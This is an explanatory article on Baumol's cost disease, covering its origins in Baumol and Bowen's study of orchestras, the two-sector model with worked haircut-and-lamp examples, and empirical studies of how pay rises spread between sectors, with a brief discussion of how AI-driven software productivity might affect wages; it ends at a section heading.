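# Baumol's cost disease and the effect of AI on wages and prices

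## What the cost disease is and where the idea came from

Baumol's cost disease, also called the Baumol effect, is the rise in the relative price of services whose productivity grows slowly, because their employers must match rising pay elsewhere in the economy. It is named after the American economist William J. Baumol, who described it in the mid-1960s with his Princeton University colleague William G. Bowen while they were studying orchestras and theaters. Economists have since applied the idea to schools, hospitals, police forces and most other work that involves serving people.

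The cost disease may explain why some prices in the United States have risen much faster than others. Since 1997, the price of college tuition has more than tripled while the price of televisions has fallen by 98 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed*. Software has also become much cheaper. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) sets the average price level of 1982–84 at 100. In October 2026, the index was 337.5 for everything urban households buy and 657.1 for medical care services. Hospital services, which have a separate starting point, cost about 4.7 times what they did in December 1996. The index was 180.0 for new vehicles and 471.4 for vehicle maintenance and repair, so fixing a car has become more expensive relative to buying one.

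### An answer from the concert hall

Baumol and Bowen set out their argument in a short article in 1965 and then at length in a book for the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation. They wanted to know why performing arts organizations were always short of money. They gathered historical accounts and collected more than 29,000 questionnaires from audiences at 153 performances. Thirty years later, in the Symphony Orchestra Institute's interview *Symphony Orchestra Economics*, Baumol recalled that the first evidence of the effect came from figures on orchestra costs that Bowen had compiled. In another interview, quoted in an appreciation of his work on the economics website VoxEU, he described waking at four in the morning with the reason for the rising costs in his head and getting up to write it down.

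The reason was a difference in technology. Baumol and Bowen (1966) wrote in *Performing Arts* that output per hour of work in the American economy had grown by roughly 2 percent a year for half a century. A car manufacturer can recover some or all of the cost of a raise because each worker now makes more cars, but an orchestra has almost no productivity growth to offset higher pay.

Baumol illustrated the problem with a half-hour horn quintet in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967), the paper that turned the observation about the arts into a general theory. Five players performing for half an hour provide two and a half hours of labor, the same amount as when the piece was written. Playing faster or using fewer players would reduce the labor but spoil the performance.

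If pay doubles everywhere over a generation while a car factory learns to build a car with half the labor, the labor cost of a car stays the same. The labor cost of the quintet doubles, even though the players are no better or worse than their predecessors and nobody has mismanaged the concert. The hall could perhaps refuse to pay more for a while, but musicians can do other work, and young people choosing a career can see what it pays.

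The cost disease began as a theoretical argument supported by some suggestive accounts, and systematic tests came later. The economist Peter Albin, in a review of the book, called the data "fragmentary" but thought the argument had enormous force without them. Baumol's 1967 paper did not document its examples, though he said he had checked the data in each case.

### The basic terms

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. Five musicians playing the half-hour quintet work a total of two and a half hours, so they produce twelve minutes of music per hour worked, the same as two centuries ago. In the car industry, according to Baumol in the 1990s, the labor needed to make one car falls by more than 3 percent a year. At 3 percent, it halves in about 23 years, so labor productivity doubles.

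Output per hour rises steadily in a progressive sector of the economy, such as car manufacturing, and slowly or not at all in a stagnant sector, such as live music. "Stagnant" refers only to output per hour, not to knowledge or skill. The arts economist Michael Rushton, in *B is for Baumol & Bowen*, points out that medicine has made great technical advances and that teachers know more about how to teach than they once did, yet a hospital still needs its nurses and a class of ten-year-olds still needs a teacher in the room all day.

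The real wage is pay measured by what it can buy. If a violinist's pay goes from $20 to $40 an hour while prices in general rise by half, the violinist's real wage rises by a third.

A relative price is the price of one thing measured in units of another, which removes the effect of general inflation. Dividing the consumer price index for medical care services (657.1) by the index for the whole basket (337.5) gives about 1.95, so medical care has nearly doubled in price relative to the average purchase since the early 1980s. The same calculation for new vehicles gives about 0.53, so their relative price fell by almost half even though their dollar prices rose.

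The labor share is the fraction of income, or of a sector's costs, that goes to workers. The larger it is, the more a raise adds to costs. If pay makes up $80 of every $100 that a concert costs, a 10 percent raise adds 8 percent to the total. In a factory where pay makes up $20 of every $100 in costs, the same raise adds 2 percent.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. If a theater raises its prices by 10 percent and sells 4 percent fewer tickets, the elasticity is −0.4, and the theater takes in more money. Economists call such demand inelastic. Baumol thought demand for college education was inelastic, because so many attractive jobs require a degree that families pay the higher fees. Demand for large houses run by a staff of servants was not inelastic, and such houses all but disappeared. According to VoxEU,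 a service with slow productivity growth either gradually disappears or becomes ever more costly, and demand greatly affects which happens.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers or producers replace one thing with another when their relative price changes. Suppose a household buys concerts and televisions, and concerts double in price relative to televisions. If the elasticity is one, the household buys half as many concerts per television and splits its spending as before. If it is one half, the number of concerts per television falls by only about 29 percent, and concerts take a larger share of spending. If it is two, the number falls by three quarters, and concerts take a smaller share. So when the elasticity is below one, a good whose relative price rises takes a growing share of the budget, even though people buy relatively less of it.

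### Labor as a means and labor as the product

Baumol divided the economy into progressive activities, which improve faster, and stagnant ones, which improve more slowly. He held that this division is not arbitrary, because an activity's place in it depends on its technology, and in particular on the part that labor plays.

In manufacturing, labor is a means of making the product. Someone who buys an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours of work went into it. If the maker finds a way to use 10 percent less labor without changing the machine's quality or price, the buyer will never notice. Engineers can therefore keep reducing labor year after year.

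In other activities, the customer is buying the labor itself. Live performance is the extreme case, but Baumol's clearest case was teaching, because parents and colleges treat class size as a measure of quality. An elementary school that puts 50 children in a room raises its output per teacher, but most parents would think the education had become worse. A lecture to 2,000 students raises the same worry. Teaching machines and closed-circuit television already existed in 1967, but Baumol did not think they had raised the limits on class size much. He wrote that only "a complete revolution in our approach to teaching" would do that.

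Baumol called the distinction a matter of degree. The jet airplane had raised the productivity of a professor who flies from New York to California to give a lecture. Self-service, supermarkets and prewrapped goods had done the same for shop workers, although he still placed retailing, in the days before barcode scanners and online shops, among the activities that could not keep improving. His classification rests on technology and can go out of date when the technology changes, so his judgment about each activity needs checking from time to time.

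The effect also depends on what one counts as output. *Does Baumol's Disease Exist?*, a study of the Royal Shakespeare Company, used program notes to measure productivity in the theater. It concluded that the disease was real but more complicated than its discoverers had supposed, because productivity was limited less by the technology of performance than by the size of auditoriums and what people would pay for tickets. If output is the number of people who hear the quintet, a bigger hall raises output per hour of playing, and a recording raises it far more.

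This is a fair objection to the claim that a musician's productivity cannot change. It is a weaker objection to the cost disease itself, which depends on continuing productivity growth. A company that moves to a hall twice the size can double its audience once, but it cannot repeat this every 23 years. Recordings and broadcasts are a stronger objection. Baumol treated them as new products that compete closely with live performance, and he told the Symphony Orchestra Institute that they helped only temporarily, since the costs of television and cinema were by then growing as fast as those of the stage.

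### Inflation, waste and profit

People who face a rising bill usually suspect one of three other causes, and the cost disease is separate from all of them.

General inflation raises prices and pay together. If every price and wage doubled, a car repair would cost the same fraction of the price of a new car as before. The cost disease changes that fraction, and it can do so without inflation. If money wages stayed fixed for twenty years, concert tickets would stay the same price while televisions became cheaper, so the relative price of concerts would rise just as it does when wages are growing.

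The cost disease is about why the cost of a service keeps rising. Inefficiency makes a service cost more than it needs to, but it can explain a steady rise only if it keeps getting worse. Baumol had in mind the reform mayors of American cities, who took office determined to cut waste and corruption and then could not find the money they expected. Removing all the waste lowers a city's budget once, but the payroll for teachers, police officers and nurses then starts climbing again from the lower level.

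The cost disease raises prices by raising the cost of production, whereas profiteering widens the margin between price and cost. Baumol's example was fine handmade pottery and glassware, which sold at "astronomical prices". He had heard that the firms earned little on these goods and kept making them for prestige. One way to test whether the cost disease is raising the price of a service today is to check whether much of the extra money goes to pay.

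Baumol showed that costs can rise without waste or greed, but a hospital can suffer from the cost disease, waste money and charge too much at once. Finding how much each contributed to a particular increase requires figures for that service.

Rushton remarks that "disease" is an odd name, because the shift in prices happens only when a society is getting richer. Baumol himself came to stress this. In *The Arts in the "New Economy"*, Baumol (2006) explains that before modern growth began, productivity hardly rose in any activity, so the slow ones could not fall far behind. The growth that makes concerts and health care relatively expensive also lets a society buy more of them if it chooses, and he described the belief that it must cut back as "a sort of money illusion". This holds for a society as a whole, but a family whose pay has lagged behind the average faces higher tuition without a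 matching rise in income.

### When the fast-improving sector is software

In his 1967 argument, Baumol assumed that money wages in the progressive sector would rise as fast as output per hour, because organized labor would notice the gains and ask for a share. He also assumed that wages in the two sectors "go up and down together", since workers can move between them, except in an activity that is disappearing.

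Software is one of the products that have become cheaper, and AI may let companies produce far more of it with fewer people. If they respond by making so much more software that they still compete hard for staff, pay will rise, schools and hospitals will have to raise pay to keep up, and the cost disease will continue. If they instead need fewer programmers, some of those programmers will look for work elsewhere, and wages in other jobs could fall too. A school that has struggled for years to hire a mathematics teacher might then fill the post without offering higher pay. AI's effect on pay in other jobs, and on the price of a hospital stay or a year of college, may therefore depend on how many workers software companies still need.

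## How faster productivity in one sector raises prices in another

In his 1967 paper, Baumol turned the story of the orchestra and the car factory into a small model of an economy. It has two sectors, and both use nothing but labor. To make it concrete, let the stagnant sector give haircuts and the progressive sector make lamps. The output of haircuts is

Y₁ = aL₁

where L₁ is the hours people spend cutting hair and a is the number of haircuts per hour, which never changes. The output of lamps is

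Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt)

where L₂ is the hours people spend making lamps, b is the number of lamps per hour at the start, and e^(rt) is the factor by which that number grows in t years at a compound rate r. Everyone earns the same hourly wage. It rises in step with productivity in lamp making, so after t years it is We^(rt), where W is the starting wage.

The labor cost of one unit is the hourly wage divided by output per hour. For a haircut, this is C₁ = We^(rt)/a, which rises without limit. For a lamp, it is C₂ = W/b, which stays constant because pay and output per hour grow at the same rate. This is Baumol's first proposition. His other three describe the effects on the stagnant sector's output, on jobs and on economic growth.

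Baumol made four assumptions. The only one he called "really essential" is that technology divides activities into progressive and stagnant ones. He ignored costs other than labor to keep the algebra simple. His assumption that wages keep up with productivity in the progressive sector affects the general price level but not relative prices.

The assumption that both sectors pay the same wage is harder to drop, and Baumol called it "far more important" than leaving out other costs. If barbers' pay stayed the same while lamp makers' pay grew, the cost of a haircut would not rise. Baumol thought this very unlikely, because the barbers' labor market would have to be sealed off from all others.

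### Thirty years of haircuts and lamps

Suppose a worker can give two haircuts or make one lamp in an hour, and pay in both jobs is $20 an hour. A haircut costs $10 and a lamp costs $20. Now let productivity in lamp making grow by 2 percent a year for 30 years while barbers' productivity stays the same. A lamp maker now produces about 1.81 lamps per hour. If pay in both jobs has risen by the same factor, to $36.23, a lamp still costs $20 and a haircut costs $18.11. The price of a haircut relative to a lamp is about 1.8 times what it was.

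This result does not depend on rising wages. Dividing the cost of a haircut by the cost of a lamp removes the wage altogether:

C₁/C₂ = (b/a)e^(rt)

The table shows the same economy after 30 years with three different levels of pay.

| Hourly pay | Price of a lamp | Price of a haircut | Haircut priced in lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36.23 | $20.00 | $18.11 | 0.91 |
| $20.00 | $11.04 | $10.00 | 0.91 |
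| $10.00 | $5.52 | $5.00 | 0.91 |

At the start, a haircut cost half a lamp. Cutting everyone's pay by the same percentage would not cure the cost disease in this model, because lamps and haircuts would become cheaper in the same proportion. Haircuts become cheaper relative to lamps only if barbers' pay falls relative to lamp makers' pay or barbers' productivity grows faster.

### When pay, markups and other costs differ

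In practice, barbers and factory workers earn different wages, and businesses charge more than their labor costs. The ratio of price to cost is the markup. With labor still the only cost, each price equals the markup times the wage divided by output per hour. Dividing one price by the other gives

relative price of haircuts = (barbers' wage ÷ lamp makers' wage) × (lamps per hour ÷ haircuts per hour) × (markup on haircuts ÷ markup on lamps)

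More generally, the relative price of a service is the ratio of wages, times the inverse ratio of productivities, times the ratio of markups.

In the 30-year example, the productivity term grows by a factor of 1.81. If barbers' pay slips 10 percent behind lamp makers' pay, the relative price of a haircut rises by a factor of 1.63. If barbershops also raise their markup by 5 percent relative to lamp makers, the factor is 1.71. Barbers' pay would have to fall to 55 percent of lamp makers' pay to cancel the whole effect of productivity.

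A change in pay and a change in how much each worker produces can have the same effect on a price, but the formula separates them. A hospital can lower its nursing cost per patient by 10 percent either by cutting nurses' pay by 10 percent or by enabling each nurse to care for 11 percent more patients. The pay cut leaves the nurses poorer, while the productivity gain leaves room for a raise. The formula can show that relative pay in hospitals rose, but not whether it rose because hospitals were short of nurses or because they hired better-qualified ones.

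Most employers also pay for buildings, materials and equipment. To allow for this, economists replace output per hour with total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. If markups stay the same and every sector pays the same prices for its other inputs, the relative price of a service grows each year by roughly

the productivity gap + (the difference in labor shares × the growth of pay relative to other input prices)

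where the productivity gap is how much faster total factor productivity grows in the progressive sector. The extra term can matter a good deal. Oulton (1999), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, a Bank of England working paper, noted that a labor-intensive product can become relatively expensive even if its industry is technologically progressive. Suppose labor makes up 80 percent of a school's costs and 20 percent of a factory's. If pay rises by 2 percent a year relative to the price of other inputs, schooling becomes about 1.2 percent a year more expensive relative to the factory's goods, even with no productivity gap at all.

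When producers have costs besides labor, the general level of pay affects relative prices. A fall in everyone's pay lowers a school's costs by a larger percentage than a factory's, because labor is a larger share of the school's costs. But the fall would have to be large to keep schooling from becoming relatively more expensive. If the factory's productivity grows 1 percent a year faster than the school's, pay would have to fall by about 1.7 percent a year relative to other input prices.

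### What demand decides

Productivity and pay determine the price of a haircut, but how many haircuts people still buy depends on demand. For his second proposition, Baumol assumed that people always split their spending between haircuts and lamps in the same proportion (an elasticity of substitution of one). The number of haircuts bought per lamp then falls toward zero. He concluded that a stagnant sector's output tends to decline "and perhaps, ultimately, to vanish" unless demand is inelastic enough to sustain it.

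That wording is a little too strong for the case he worked out. If the division of spending between haircuts and lamps stays constant, so does the division of workers. Barbers then give as many haircuts as before while the number of lamps grows, so haircuts shrink only as a share of total output.

In the third proposition, the number of haircuts per lamp stays the same, perhaps because people will not go without haircuts or because a government subsidizes them. A growing share of workers must then cut hair. If half of all workers are barbers at the start, 64 percent are barbers after 30 years and 88 percent after a century.

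Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, found the condition that separates these cases. Their model has any number of sectors and includes capital as well as labor. The relative price of two consumer goods grows at a rate equal to the gap in total factor productivity growth between their sectors. The ratio of jobs in the slower sector to jobs in the faster one grows at that same rate multiplied by one minus the elasticity of substitution, and so does the ratio of spending. The slower sector's share of jobs and spending therefore grows if the elasticity is below one and shrinks if it is above one. Applied to haircuts and lamps, with workers evenly divided at the start, the rule gives these results after 30 years:

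| Elasticity of substitution | Haircuts' share of jobs and spending | Number of haircuts | Number of lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | up 29% | up 29% |
| 0.5 | 57% | up 15% | up 54% |
| 1 | 50% | unchanged | up 81% |
| 2 | 36% | down 29% | up 133% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, people get more haircuts than before, even though each one costs 1.8 times as many lamps. A service can therefore take up a growing share of spending while its supply also grows.

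The elasticity of substitution depends on how finely one divides the economy. For broad groups such as goods and services, Ngai and Pissarides think it is well below one, because studies have found that services' share of spending changes much more than their share of the quantities people consume. For close substitutes, it may be far above one. Their example is typewriters and word processors. In their model, workers move to whichever of the two improves faster.

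Baumol expected the outcome for each stagnant service to depend on demand. Hand-worked furniture and made-to-measure clothes had already become luxuries, and he thought haute cuisine might follow. Theaters might have to rely on donations. He also expected amateurs to take over some of the music, cooking and woodworking that professionals used to do, which worried him because he thought the quality would suffer.

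Rising incomes can also move workers between sectors. Ngai and Pissarides assume that when people become richer, they increase their spending on everything in the same proportion. But Baumol thought that families spend a growing share of their income on college as they become richer, which would draw workers into teaching even if tuition never rose.

### Whether growth must slow down

If workers keep moving to a sector that does not improve, the economy as a whole should improve more slowly. Baumol's fourth proposition gives the rate. When the number of haircuts per lamp stays the same, total output grows at

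r/(1 + Ke^(rt))

where K is the number of barbers per lamp maker at the start. This is the growth rate of productivity in lamp making multiplied by the share of workers who still make lamps. In the example, growth starts at 1 percent a year, falls to about 0.7 percent after 30 years and is down to about 0.24 percent after a century.

The slowdown in the United States has been much milder. In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) estimated that total factor productivity grew by 0.57 percent a year between 1949 and 2019, and would have grown by 0.81 percent a year if each industry had kept its early postwar share of the economy. The gap was widest in the 1980s, at almost half a percentage point a year, and had shrunk to 0.13 points by the 2010s.

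They expect the future loss to be smaller than the past one, partly because goods now make up only about a fifth of the American economy, so few workers are left to move out of them. They also found that households readily switch between slow-improving and fast-improving services, with an elasticity above one, but not between goods and services. This switching would keep the slowest services from dominating the economy. However, the finding covers broad groups of services, and some slow-improving services, such as nursing, may have no close substitute.

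Including capital also weakens Baumol's fourth proposition. Ngai and Pissarides point out that he left it out only for simplicity. Factories make the equipment that every other sector uses, so barbers can have more and better tools even if their methods never improve. If capital earns a third of income and equipment per worker grows by 2 percent a year, output per worker in such a sector still grows by about 0.7 percent a year.

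In their model, total output can grow at a constant rate even while workers move to the slow sectors, as long as output is measured in units of manufactured goods. Growth is not quite constant when output is adjusted with an ordinary price index instead. They found that the two measures of income per person are almost indistinguishable for the United States since 1929.

Slow sectors can also speed up growth if they sell to other businesses. Oulton compared an economy that produces cars and haircuts with one that produces cars and business services, where only the car makers buy the services. Suppose productivity grows by 2 percent a year in car making and 0.5 percent in the other industry. If 60 percent of workers are barbers, overall productivity grows by 1.1 percent a year, the weighted average. If 60 percent of workers provide business services, it grows by 2.3 percent, because the formula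 is now

growth in car making + (share of workers in business services × growth in business services)

When car makers become more productive, they get more cars out of everything they use, including accountants' work. A worker who moves from the assembly line to an accounting firm still helps produce cars, and any improvement in accounting increases car output further.

Oulton showed that workers will move this way if car makers can easily replace their own labor with services they buy (an elasticity of substitution above one). Accounting becomes more expensive relative to cars, as Baumol would predict, but car makers choose between buying accounting and using their own labor, and accounting becomes cheaper relative to labor.

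Baumol accepted the result and told an interviewer that Oulton was "absolutely right" (Hartwig and Krämer 2017, *The Growth Disease at 50*). The result does not apply to services that people buy for their own use, which include most health care and education. It also does not hold if productivity in the supplying industry is falling. Hartwig and Krämer found that measured productivity in business services had fallen in all six large economies they studied, so the growth of those services had slowed those economies.

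Oulton doubts these figures because they would mean that firms are forgetting what they know. Statistical offices do measure the output of such firms poorly. When Hartwig and Krämer replaced the negative growth rates in finance and business services with zero, the overall movement of workers and spending between industries still lowered growth everywhere except Germany. Oulton's more generous correction makes the effect positive in France, Germany and Japan, but not in Italy, Britain or the United States. His reasoning is sound, but the evidence that this movement has raised growth in practice is weak. Even where it has, the service whose productivity grows slowly still becomes more expensive relative to the goods.

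### Who can afford the more expensive service

Baumol argued that a growing economy can afford its more expensive services. He based this view on a point the economist Joan Robinson made in a note to him, which he recalled in an essay for Policy Options. Productivity is rising in almost every sector, though slowly in some, so almost everything takes less labor to produce than before. If labor is the real cost of a product, hardly anything is becoming more expensive.

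A haircut takes half an hour of a barber's time, so a customer who earns the same wage as the barber must work half an hour to pay for it, both at the start and 30 years later. A lamp takes an hour's work at the start but only 33 minutes by the end. The customer can then buy both and have 27 minutes' pay left over, almost enough for a second haircut.

People can spend a much larger share of their income on health care and still buy more of everything else, if their income grows enough. In Policy Options, Baumol calculated that if health care costs kept rising as they had in the recent past, they would take 62 percent of the average person's income in 2105, up from 15 percent in 2005. That would leave 38 percent for everything else. But if income, measured by how much of everything else it can buy, grew by 2 percent a year, it would be about seven times as large after a century, and 38 percent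 of it would buy more than three times as much as 85 percent did in 2005. If productivity stopped growing everywhere, the cost disease would end, but people would be worse off than if productivity had kept growing.

A society can therefore keep buying as much health care as it does now and still have more of other things, though it cannot afford an unlimited amount. The Incidental Economist's *The Cost Disease*, a commentary on Baumol's 2012 book, explains that the outcome depends on how fast other things become cheaper and how much more of them people want. Food became cheaper over the past century, and Americans bought more of it, but not enough to use up the savings, so they could spend the rest on health care.

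Even when the average person becomes richer, a worker whose pay doesn't rise can become poorer. Suppose one worker's pay stays at $20 an hour for 30 years while everyone else's rises to $36.23. Lamps still cost $20, so an hour of this worker's pay still buys one. But haircuts have gone from $10 to $18.11, so an hour's pay now buys about 1.1 haircuts instead of two.

Baumol accepted in Policy Options that some people would still be poor and that governments would probably have to pay for some of their care. LSE's *Book Review* (2012), a review of the 2012 book, goes further and argues that governments should strengthen redistribution to people who are poor or ill instead of trying to slow the growth of health spending. In Baumol's model nobody can fall behind, because everyone earns the same wage and there are no profits. In a real economy, company owners may keep much of the gain from higher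 productivity. National income could then grow enough to pay for more expensive schools and hospitals while many families' pay did not.

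## How a pay rise in one sector reaches workers in another

Baumol assumed that people could move between barbering and lamp making, so both jobs paid the same wage in his model. In a real economy, wage transmission, the spread of a raise from a factory to barbershops, schools and hospitals, depends on four conditions. Higher productivity must raise pay in the progressive sector. Workers in the progressive and stagnant sectors must be able to do each other's jobs. Enough of them must move, or be able to threaten to. Employers in the stagnant sector must respond by paying more. Each condition holds only in some places.

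### When higher productivity raises pay

The revenue from an hour of lamp making is the number of lamps made times the price of a lamp. If output per hour doubles and competition halves the price, that revenue stays the same. Lamp makers' pay then depends on how many more lamps people buy.

If people buy three times as many lamps at half the price, lamp companies need 50 percent more hours of work and must bid workers away from barbershops. If people buy only 50 percent more lamps, the companies need a quarter fewer hours, and some lamp makers will look for work as barbers. Haircuts become more expensive relative to lamps in both cases, unless barbers' pay falls by half, but barbershops have to raise pay only in the first case, when lamp companies are hiring.

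So higher output in the progressive sector raises pay elsewhere only if employers there try to hire more workers or pay their existing workers more. Pay can rise without extra hiring if a union wins a share of the gains, as Baumol expected, or if the new methods require scarce skills. In American farming, for example, harvests grew between 1930 and 2000 while the sector's share of the workforce fell from 21.5 percent to 1.9 percent. Wages in the towns rose over those decades because other industries were hiring.

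### The price of a haircut in rich and poor countries

A haircut costs more in a rich country than in a poor one, although the barber is no faster. The usual explanation is the Balassa–Samuelson effect, named after the economists Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson, who each proposed it in 1964.

Suppose lamps sell for $20 all over the world. A worker in a rich country makes two an hour and a worker in a poor country makes one every two hours, so if labor is the only cost, they earn $40 and $10 an hour. Barbers in both countries give two haircuts an hour and must earn about as much as lamp makers in their own country, so a haircut costs $20 in the rich country and $5 in the poor one. In this theory, higher productivity raises pay because a small country can sell many more lamps abroad without lowering the world price.

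However, comparing prices between countries does not prove the theory. Poor countries also have more labor relative to machinery and buildings, which would make haircuts cheap there even if factories were equally productive everywhere. A better test is to follow the same countries over time.

Cardi and Restout (2014), in *Imperfect mobility of labor across sectors*, measured how relative productivity growth affected relative prices and pay in 14 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. They divided each economy into traded industries, such as manufacturing and finance, and industries that mostly do not trade internationally, such as construction, shops, hotels and personal services. If workers moved freely between the two groups, a 1 percent rise in the relative productivity of traded industries would raise the relative price of non-traded output by 1 percent and leave relative pay unchanged.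 They found that the relative price rose by 0.78 percent and that relative pay in the non-traded industries fell by 0.27 percent.

Over 30 years with a 2 percent annual productivity gap, those estimates imply that services become 59 percent more expensive relative to traded goods, instead of 81 percent, and that service workers' pay falls about 15 percent behind. Transmission is therefore strong but incomplete, and it varies widely by country. For each 1 percent of productivity gap, service workers' relative pay fell by 0.14 percent in Britain and Belgium and by 0.59 percent in Germany. In countries where more workers moved between the two groups of industries, pay kept up better and prices rose more, as the theory predicts. Because the wage figures are hourly averages, part of the fall in relative pay could come from a change in who works in services.

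Cardi and Restout also modelled what happens to pay when it is hard for workers to change sectors. In their simplest model, which leaves out capital, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between traded and non-traded output. If it is above one, buyers switch to the cheaper traded goods so readily that factories need more workers, and service pay lags behind factory pay. If it is below one, services need more workers, and service pay rises faster. Once the model includes investment, service pay can lag in either case.

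### Who could do the other job

Some workers can change sectors much more easily than others. A physics teacher might become a software engineer, as Kemeny and Osman point out in a study of American technology clusters, but the average barber probably won't. Changing sectors can also be expensive. One estimate that Cardi and Restout cite puts the cost at 50 to 75 percent of a year's average earnings.

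A pay rise in one sector can still reach workers who would never move into that sector themselves. Suppose a software company hires a hospital's data analyst, and the hospital replaces the analyst with a mathematics teacher. The school then has to find another teacher, even though none of its teachers learned to program. Monte (2013) models a similar chain between places. Workers commute to a booming town from the next town, which leaves fewer workers there and raises their pay, and the effect then spreads farther out. The upward pressure on pay should weaken at each step if some employers fill the gap with new graduates or people who were out of work.

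New entrants to the workforce can respond to higher pay in another sector without giving up a career. *Natural Resource Booms, Human Capital, and Earnings* (2023) compared Texas public school students in areas with and without rock suitable for fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. During the boom, low-achieving high school students in the fracking areas worked more, earned more and became less likely to graduate. They were still earning more at ages 24 and 25. If higher pay leads some young people to choose work over school, it may well lead others to choose engineering over teaching, though that choice takes longer to affect the number of teachers.

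Licences and long training slow the spread of pay changes between occupations, but not equally in both directions. A nurse can freely leave a hospital for an office job, so a nursing licence does little to protect the hospital from a boom elsewhere. But an office worker who loses a job cannot quickly become a nurse. Pay in licensed work may therefore rise with a boom elsewhere more readily than it falls with a slump. When the booming occupation is itself slow to enter, its higher pay spreads slowly, so a shortage of surgeons, for instance, will not soon raise the pay of barbers.

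### A threat to leave

Workers can sometimes get a raise without changing jobs. *Economy Wide Spillovers From Booms* (Green, Morissette and Sand, 2017) retells a newspaper story about Cathy McClure, who lost a good job at a forklift factory in the 2008 recession. When the factory reopened and offered her $15 an hour, she used the offer to negotiate a raise at the job she already had.

Green and colleagues looked for the same effect on a large scale in Canada's oil boom. Mining, oil and gas employed only about 1.5 percent of Canadian workers, too few for their own pay to raise the national average much. But many people kept their homes in other provinces and commuted long distances to the oil fields. The researchers used the tax records of all Canadian filers from 2000 to 2012 to identify these commuters and measure the pay of neighbors who stayed behind.

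Pay rose more for those neighbors in areas where commuting had become a more valuable option. On Cape Breton Island, on the Atlantic coast, the average real wage rose 19 percent, and the oil boom accounted for about two-thirds of that. In Toronto, where very few people commuted to the oil provinces, the boom had almost no effect on wages. About five-sixths of the effect remained after the researchers allowed for changes in local employment, which suggests that most of it came from bargaining rather than a shortage of workers.

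People who moved away permanently had no such effect on pay at home. Green and colleagues attribute this to higher house prices in the boom provinces, which cancel the gain from moving there, so threatening to move gives workers little bargaining power. Commuters avoid this problem because they earn the oil wage while keeping their cheaper houses.

They attribute 49 percent of the rise in Canada's average real wage to the boom, counting its effects both inside and outside the oil provinces. This figure depends on their model of bargaining and combines several estimates, so it is less certain than the contrast between Cape Breton and Toronto. The same method gives an effect about one-tenth as large in the United States, where the boom was smaller relative to the economy and fewer people commuted to it.

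### When the employer does not raise pay

The Texas oil boom put schools under the same kind of pressure, but teachers' pay did not rise. *How Local Economic Conditions Affect School Finances, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement* (Marchand and Weber, 2019) compared school districts above oil-bearing shale with districts that had none. It used the depth of the shale to estimate how much oil a district had, because teachers' pay could not have affected that depth.

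| Outcome, 2001–2014 | Change in the average shale oil district, relative to districts without shale |
|---|---|
| Private-sector pay | up 19% |
| State and local government pay | up 2% |
| Teachers' pay | no increase |
| School spending per student | up 20% |
| School payroll per student | no increase |

School districts took in more revenue during the boom, so lack of money does not explain the result. Texas taxes oil wells as property, and the boom added more than a million dollars per student to the local tax base. Districts spent the extra revenue on buildings and debt payments and also cut their tax rates. Marchand and Weber attribute this choice partly to state rules, which even out operating budgets between districts but leave each district to pay for its own buildings.

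Annual teacher turnover rose by 1.7 percentage points, the share of teachers with less than five years' experience rose by 3.2 points, and a smaller percentage of students passed the state tests. Inexperienced teachers earn less, so their larger share would lower the average salary a little, but not enough to hide a raise close to 19 percent. The comparison also leaves out any raise that teachers received throughout Texas. It still shows that a local boom can make schooling worse without raising teachers' pay, so the damage would not appear in figures on pay alone.

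A government that sets one pay scale for a whole country can also spread a raise. In English hospitals, for example, medical staff earn almost the same everywhere. If a union wins higher pay for all nurses because London hospitals cannot fill their posts, a hospital in a town with plenty of applicants has to pay it too. Hall, Propper and Van Reenen studied a different effect of this system in *Can Pay Regulation Kill?* They expected hospitals in high-wage areas to have trouble recruiting, with a risk of worse care.

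Some employers can hold pay down because their workers have few other places to work. The only hospital in a town can pay its nurses less than their work is worth to it and lose only some of them. If pay rises at a factory two hours away, the hospital may not need to raise its own. A new employer in the town, or a job that nurses can do from home, would make it harder for the hospital to hold pay down, and pay could then rise even if the hospital's productivity had not changed.

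### Technology clusters

Software and electronics companies pay well, so they might substantially raise other workers' pay in the cities that attract them. In *The wider effects of high-technology employment*, Kemeny and Osman followed American metropolitan areas from 2001 to 2015 and measured pay, adjusted for local living costs, in work that serves local customers, such as shops, restaurants and health care. To separate the effect of technology jobs from other local changes, they also predicted each area's growth in those jobs from the industry's growth in the rest of the country.

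When technology employment grew by 10 percent, real pay in local services rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percent. Doubling technology jobs would raise that pay by only about 1 to 6 percent. The gain was about zero in the industries that require the least schooling and larger in those that require the most, where workers have a better chance of moving into technology. Skilled services may also have gained because technology workers are good customers.

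Kemeny and Osman favor the second explanation. When they excluded education, health care and the arts, the industries economists most often associate with the cost disease, the effect on the remaining industries was no smaller. This is evidence that higher pay for engineers was not working mainly through schools and hospitals. It is not strong evidence against the cost disease, which should affect any employer that competes for the same workers, including a restaurant.

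Higher housing costs can cancel out workers' pay gains. *The Wider Impacts of High-Technology Employment* (2017), an earlier draft of the same study, estimated that 1,000 new technology jobs raised yearly pay in local services by about $80, but by less than $20 after adjusting for living costs. In the cities with the strictest building rules, real pay fell. The later version found that living costs made little difference in the average city and that technology growth did not systematically lower real pay, so the loss may be limited to a few expensive places. Where it occurs, customers pay more for a haircut, but much of the barber's raise goes toward rent.

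Other studies also found weak effects on the lowest-paid workers. An analysis of American metropolitan areas from 2010 to 2018, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that adding technology jobs did not change wage growth for other local workers. *Do low-skilled workers gain from high-tech employment growth?*, by Lee and Clarke, examined 182 local labor markets in Britain between 2009 and 2015. Every ten new high-technology jobs created about seven jobs in local services, six of them for low-skilled workers. Pay rose for workers with mid-level skills. Average pay for low-skilled workers fell because many of the new jobs paid badly, although someone who had been unemployed could still be better off.

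The pay rises from the Canadian oil boom probably spread further because an oil field needs drivers, cooks and welders as well as engineers, so many more people could credibly threaten to leave for a job there. But the oil companies and the technology clusters were both adding jobs. Kemeny and Osman measured the effect of more technology workers, not of more software. If a company doubled its output while cutting staff, the barbershop next door would face no new competition for workers and might get some new applicants.

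## What the record shows for the economy, health care and education

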